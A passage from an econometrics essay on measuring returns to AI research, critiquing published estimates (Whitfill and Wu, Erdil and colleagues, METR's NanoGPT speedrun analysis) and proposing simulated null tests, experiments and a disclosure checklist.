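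Suppose, as an extreme case, that no company's headcount ever changed, and that compute really did respond to relative prices with an elasticity of 2.58, plus some noise. The first regression would recover roughly 2.58. The second would return a coefficient of exactly one on training compute, an elasticity of exactly zero and an R² of one. Real headcounts did change, so the actual estimates need not be exactly one and zero, but the way the second regression is constructed pushes them toward those values. Errors in the data push them the same way, because if an estimate of training compute is twice the true figure, both sides of the equation rise by the same amount, just as they would if the true coefficient were one.

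If companies ran more experiments per training run as compute became cheaper, assuming a constant ratio also leaves out that response, which is part of what s should measure. All this is an inference from the method Whitfill and Wu describe, not a finding they report. They do warn that their estimate for experiments "could be badly wrong" because it in effect assumes a constant number of experiments.

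They also suggest a test for choosing between the regressions. If the first is correct, adding training compute should not change the elasticity. This test would be reasonable if research compute were measured independently, but it is not reasonable with their data, because in the extreme case the elasticity falls to zero even though the first regression is correct.

The first regression has the same weakness as any regression in levels. Compute per employee rose steeply while compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so the slope is close to the ratio of the two trends. Companies may have bought more compute because it was cheaper, or because they had learned that larger models work better and investors were willing to pay for them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growing training runs account for much of the variation. A separate constant for each company removes permanent differences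 between companies but not the common trend. A constant for each year would remove that trend, but the regression would then estimate 15 coefficients from only 27 observations, and in 2014 and 2015 there is no other company to compare DeepMind with.

Their robustness checks vary the sample and the data. Standard errors, clustered by company except in the DeepMind row, are in brackets.

| Version | Observations | s, first regression | s, with training compute added |
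|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the first regression, a different calculation of compute prices moves the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, from above one to below it, so the results are not qualitatively similar throughout, as Whitfill and Wu describe them. The estimates in the last column are more stable, and five of the six are within 0.13 of zero. But every row keeps the one-third rule, and that construction would produce stable estimates near zero anyway. The instrument, local wages for skilled workers, does not solve the problem of trends either. These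 wages are supposed to affect the use of compute only through what AI companies pay, but they have also risen over time, along with everything else that made companies buy more compute.

The reported precision is doubtful because the data cover only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also give larger standard errors that allow for errors in the underlying data (0.66 for the first regression and 0.42 for the second). Using these and the critical value of 3.18 for four clusters, we get intervals from 0.5 to 4.7 and from −1.4 to 1.2. Both include one, so neither regression shows whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements.

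The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the training compute for years without a major model repeats the previous year's figure. (The stated years also add up to 25 observations, not 27.) Whitfill and Wu disclose most of these limits and ask readers to treat the results with caution. Better regressions on the same data would not help much, because the data lack a measured series of research compute. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems.

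### Vision, reinforcement learning and language models

The most often quoted estimates of r for AI itself rest on a single average growth rate of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues had one such rate for each of their four other software fields, and the rate for SAT solvers was especially rough. They derived it from a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

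One growth rate cannot determine the parameters of the Jones law, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the parameters, called the *prior*, and updates it with the data. Their prior for r was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Years | r, median | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
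| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

A single number can shrink an interval this much mainly because of the assumptions. Erdil and colleagues set the time scale of the prior so that input and efficiency would typically both grow exponentially, and when they do, r has to be near the ratio of their growth rates. For vision and reinforcement learning, the medians almost equal that ratio. The intervals usefully allow for departures from balanced growth, but they are valid only if the Jones law holds, and Erdil and colleagues stress that the data are too scarce to test it.

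The data also cannot show whether research matters, because the prior allows only positive values of λ. The 90% interval for vision, 0.29 to 6.02, is therefore not evidence against a λ of zero. The median of 1.41 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.7 times as fast, whereas Whitfill and Wu, like most of this literature, assume that λ is at most one.

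For language models, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to counts of papers. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval above one. Their other calculation used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research input grew by about 1.15 a year, so

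r = 1.1/1.15 = 0.96

Changing the measure of input thus halves the estimate and moves it across the threshold. The output data cannot show which measure is better, because efficiency grows at a constant rate in both calculations.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If r were 0.96, progress would gradually slow down instead.

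Tadepalli treats this uncertainty more fully, giving a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 around his central estimate of 1.07 for returns in efficiency. In his simulations, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of cases. That share rises from zero when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its assumed range to 85% when it is in the fastest fifth. He concludes that better measurement of efficiency would do more than anything else to resolve the question. This is right within his model, but the model assumes a positive λ, so the 49% is the probability of acceleration given that research effort drives progress and gives no weight to the no-input model.

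## Simulate the case of no effect, and look for variation that does not trend

Textbook critical values assume independent errors or long samples, and an analyst with ten trending observations has neither. The analyst can instead simulate many datasets in which research has no effect and apply the same method to each. If many of the simulated t statistics are at least as large as the real one, the analyst has no reason to reject the model in which research has no effect.

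### The procedure

```
t_real = t statistic from the real data

for each plausible persistence ρ of the errors in efficiency:
    fit the no-input model to efficiency (drift, size of shocks)
    fit drift, size of shocks and persistence to input, separately
    repeat 10,000 times:
        draw an efficiency series and an unrelated input series
        process both exactly like the real data
        run the same regression and store t_sim
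    p(ρ) = (1 + number of t_sim at or above t_real) / 10,001
    c(ρ) = value that 5% of the t_sim exceed

for each ρ, and for λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1:
    repeat 10,000 times:
        draw an input series
        generate efficiency from the Jones law with this λ, and β = λ/r
        process both series, run the regression, store t_sim
    power(ρ, λ) = share of t_sim above c(ρ)
```

The program has to process the simulated data exactly as the analyst processed the real data before the regression. If the real headcount comes from three surveys, the program keeps the simulated headcount for those three years and interpolates the rest. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues averaged the number of tests over the previous 30 days, so the program averages the simulated input series the same way. If the efficiency series is built from records, the program takes the running maximum of the simulated series.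 If the analyst tried four lags and kept the best, the program has to do that too.

We can approximate the result by hand for the levels regression in the worked example. We keep the ten values of input and replace efficiency with an unrelated random walk that gains one doubling a year, with yearly shocks of 0.28 doublings. The t statistic is then typically about 18, and most values lie between roughly 15 and 28. The t statistic from the real data is 20, about what we would expect if input had no effect.

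The assumed persistence matters more when the regression includes a time term. The next table holds input fixed again and multiplies the ordinary critical value by the ratio of the true standard error to the reported one. A full simulation would give somewhat higher values, because persistent errors also make the reported standard error more variable.

| Persistence of the errors | Approximate 5% critical value, worked example with a time term |
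|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 (random walk) | 4.6 |

A t statistic of 4 would therefore reject the no-input model if persistence is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8, and ten observations are too few to distinguish these values. Using the persistence estimated from the residuals makes the test too lenient because that estimate is biased downward. It is safer to report p-values for the whole range of persistence and rely on the largest p-value.

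The same approach works for likelihood tests. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their statistic for US productivity does not follow the long-sample distribution used to compute its p-value. They also simulated their fitted models, which included an effect of research, and compared the paths with the real series by eye. To replace the p-value, they would have to simulate the fitted model without that effect (λ = 0), refit the model to each artificial series with and without the effect, and record the difference in likelihood.

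The results also depend on the form of the noise. Erdil and colleagues compare a law in which each unit of research has independent luck with one in which all research done at the same time shares the same luck. They report that this choice substantially affects their estimates of λ, β and r. In the version they fitted to Stockfish, λ controls the size of the random shocks as well as the average speed of progress. The test could therefore reject λ = 0 partly because progress was more erratic when more research was being done, even if it was no faster. Simulating the null with several kinds of noise would show how much this affects the test.

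The second half of the program measures power. Setting β to λ/r, where r is the observed ratio of growth rates, keeps simulated efficiency growing at about the real pace. For the worked example, a formula gives a rough estimate of power in a favourable case, where the analyst already knows β, allows θ to drift steadily, and estimates λ from input's departures from trend. With independent yearly shocks of 0.28 doublings, a 5% test detects a λ of 1 about a quarter of the time. It detects a λ of 0.4, close to the Stockfish estimate, about 9% of the time, only slightly above its 5% false-positive rate.

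If input kept swinging by the same amount, an 80% chance of detecting a λ of 1 would take about 30 years of data, and a λ of 0.4 would take about 180. With swings twice as large, a quarter as many years would be enough. So it is usually better to look for data in which input moves sharply than to wait for more years of steady growth.

### Differences between laboratories and domains

With data on several laboratories, an analyst can give each year its own constant. These *year effects* remove everything that moved all the laboratories equally, including the common trend. The analyst can then check whether laboratories whose research input grew faster than their rivals' also had larger efficiency gains.

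Year effects also absorb the gains from knowledge that laboratories share. Suppose that when one of four laboratories doubles its research, its own efficiency rises by 0.4 doublings and each rival gains 0.3 by copying. The regression captures only the difference between these gains, so it estimates an effect of 0.1. If all four doubled their research, each would gain 0.4 plus three times 0.3, or 1.3 doublings, which is the relevant figure for a forecast about the whole field.

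The opposite error is possible if input responds to progress, as it may have for Stockfish. For example, a laboratory with a promising method can raise more money and hire more people. Nobody outside the companies can currently run this regression, because the companies don't publish efficiency by year, and the company data that Whitfill and Wu assembled include no efficiency series.

Research fields offer another comparison. Erdil and colleagues give the doubling time of efficiency in four software fields and its ratio to input growth, from which we can recover the growth of input:

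| Field | Input, doublings a year | Efficiency, doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| SAT solvers | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Linear programming | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Fields that grew faster also progressed faster. A line through the four points has a slope of 1.28 with a standard error of 0.24, and even with two degrees of freedom the 95% interval, 0.25 to 2.3, excludes zero. A common time trend can't produce this pattern. But the two fast fields benefited from deep learning and the two slow ones are decades older, so the four points amount to little more than one comparison. Deep learning may have both made progress easier and attracted researchers. The periods also differ, from four years for reinforcement learning to 21 for SAT solvers.

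### Abrupt changes in research input

An outside event that suddenly cuts or raises research input could be the kind of instrument that Stockfish lacks. Local opposition to data centres might be one such event. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 projects cancelled for this reason in the United States in the first three months of 2026. A company that loses a planned site has less compute for experiments than it intended, regardless of the state of its algorithms.

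Such an event identifies λ, the immediate response, because the level of efficiency barely changes in a few months. It provides little information about β, and therefore about r. The effect is also small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose a laboratory gains one doubling a year, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.28 doublings, and loses half its research input for a year. Its expected gain falls to 0.5 doublings if λ is 1, and to 0.76 if λ is 0.4. Even if we knew the normal growth rate exactly, we would need about three such events in the first case and eleven in the second to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

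Companies can also reduce the effect of the shock by renting compute elsewhere or by protecting their most valuable experiments. A cancelled data centre may shrink the final training runs too, so the analyst needs an efficiency measure that corrects for their size. The analyst has to date the shock from records of the input, because searching the efficiency series for a bend and then finding an event to match it brings back the problems of estimated trend breaks.

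### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun fixes the hardware, the text and the target score, so growing compute can't cause the upward bias that Chan and colleagues warn of. It also excludes improvements that need scale. Chan and colleagues' example is the transformer, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that efficiency at this small scale grows about 1.6-fold a year, and warns that some of the tricks probably won't carry over to larger models.

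The public log has unusually detailed results but does not include hours worked. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records with their times and methods. For example, tuning the learning rate and changing the position embeddings cut training from 45 minutes to 31.4, and a new optimizer called Muon then cut it to 24.9.

METR (2026) tried to reconstruct those hours in *Expenditure Horizon*. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records together took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster. A language model then estimated the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates for those six were too low, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. The total came to about 1,650 hours by April 2026, and since early 2025 each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours.

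The hours per 1% stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If λ is 1, the hours needed for a 1% gain are proportional to A^β, so constant hours over one doubling of efficiency imply that β is near zero and r is unbounded. METR finds this stability surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The implied r is also sensitive to changes in the hours. If they had risen from 16 to 23 over that doubling, β would be 0.5 and r would be 2. If they had risen to 32, r would be 1. The correction factor of 1.58 is based on six records and has a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62, so a bias that drifted by 40% in a year could easily go unnoticed.

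Including the early records changes the answer. Each 1% cost about $200 of labour before 2025 and about $2,500 later. Comparing the typical efficiency in the two periods gives a β of roughly 1.5 and an r of roughly 0.7, which is below the threshold. But METR (2026), in an earlier note on the speedrun, classified most of the first 20 records as imports or adaptations of published techniques. The labour figures omit the hours other people had already spent on that research, so the low early cost and the high β are partly accounting errors.

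With dozens of records, an analyst can also test whether records that took more work brought larger gains. In METR's data, the estimated hours explain none of the variation in speedup (R² = 0.00). This is weak evidence against an effect of research because the hours are so noisy, and noise in them biases the slope towards zero. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the language model estimated about 7. One contributor also spent some 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR could not assign to any record.

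Timing adds another error. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the next contributor's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the same code and 86.22 seconds with the improvement. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record. This corrects for the machine, but it makes the official series a running total of measured differences. The errors in those differences accumulate, so the measurement error behaves like a random walk.

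Logs of AI agents' attempts could supply the missing failures. Prime Intellect ran agents on the speedrun and released about 10,000 run logs, including runs that didn't work. The agents searched well through known options but needed new human records to keep improving, so part of the research input still came from outside the logs.

### Experiments with assigned budgets

In an experiment, the experimenter sets the input, so it can't depend on the trend or on how promising an idea is. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to AI researchers and comparing their algorithmic progress. They also suggest testing whether methods found in small training runs work in large ones, and changing data and algorithms separately to see which drives the gains.

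Teams differ a lot in skill and luck, so such an experiment needs many teams or a large difference in budget between groups. Suppose the logarithm of a team's progress has a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ for compute is 0.4. If one group gets twice the budget of the other, the experiment needs about 51 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With four times the budget, 13 per group are enough.

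Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well as compute to measure how far one can replace the other. They admit that this is expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could spend even less by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Although the answers would be opinions, they would be about the causal effect.

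METR's agent runs are a small version of the second option. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each and started them from a record set in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the code again. The budgets were known and every attempt was recorded, so these runs are better documented than the human record. However, the results describe how quickly those agents ran out of ideas, and human researchers may run out more slowly.

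A short experiment mainly identifies λ. To estimate β, one could start comparable teams from an early and a late version of the same program and compare the effort each 1% improvement takes. METR did start some agents from a November 2024 record, but the agents' training data included later solutions. One agent wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". Human teams would have the same advantage if they had followed the field.

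Experiments also measure effects on individual teams rather than on the whole field. Randomly assigned teams work for months using everyone else's published knowledge, so the results exclude whatever their own discoveries would later contribute to others. And only the few companies that train the largest models can afford to run tests at that scale.

### Years in which AI does part of the research

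Waiting for more data also has a drawback, because AI systems now do some of the research, which changes what the input series measures. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, an assumption they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. A headcount for 2026 leaves out a growing part of the effort.

Cunningham and colleagues use a spending-weighted measure of research input that also includes inference compute, which runs AI systems on research tasks. They find no public data on it, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research compute kept tripling each year, this input was growing at a logarithmic rate of about 10 a year, compared with 1.1 for human researchers and experimental compute.

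The effect on r depends on coding inference's share of research spending, which is unpublished. If that share was 5% at the end of those six months, it was about 0.05% at the start. With the starting share as the weight, total input grows at 1.10 and r stays at 1.0, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. With the final share, input grows at 1.56 and r falls to 0.7. They keep the lower growth rate because they think the share is still small and their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

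Surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up technical work. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in one survey and about 4 times among Anthropic's staff, though they consider the last figure very likely too high. A gain of 1.4 to 4 times is equivalent to between half a doubling and two doublings of labour that headcounts don't include. Adding this to the 5.4 doublings of input in the worked example would lower the ratio of growth rates from 1.67 to between 1.5 and 1.2.

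Causation now also runs from efficiency to input. Better algorithms make AI systems cheaper and more capable, and companies respond by using more of them in research. Even if research had no effect on progress, an unusually good year for efficiency would be followed by an unusually large rise in measured input. The two series would then be related even after detrending, and a test based on simulating them independently would wrongly reject the no-input model. For these years, the simulated null has to include an effect of efficiency on input, but no effect of input on efficiency. Balanced growth also becomes doubtful, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

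Companies could fill many of the gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish yearly research spending with a suitable price index, staff numbers by role, and the compute they use for experiments and for inference in research.

### What a report of r should disclose

1. The input measure, the years in which someone actually measured it, the method used to fill the others, and any known input it omits, especially AI labour.
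2. The efficiency measure, the size of model it applies to, and whether it concerns training or running a model.
3. The number of independent time points, next to the number of rows.
4. The plain ratio of growth rates, next to any regression estimate.
5. The variation that identifies the estimate: the shared trend, departures from it, differences between laboratories, or an experiment.
6. Every value or prior that the analyst assumed for λ, β or the weight on compute, and how r changes without it.
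7. All the lags, periods and specifications the analyst tried.
8. The simulated p-value for the no-input model over a range of persistence, and the power to detect a stated λ.
9. The interval for r measured against the threshold that applies, which is one only if compute does not limit research.
10. The data and code, including the steps that turned raw counts into the series used.
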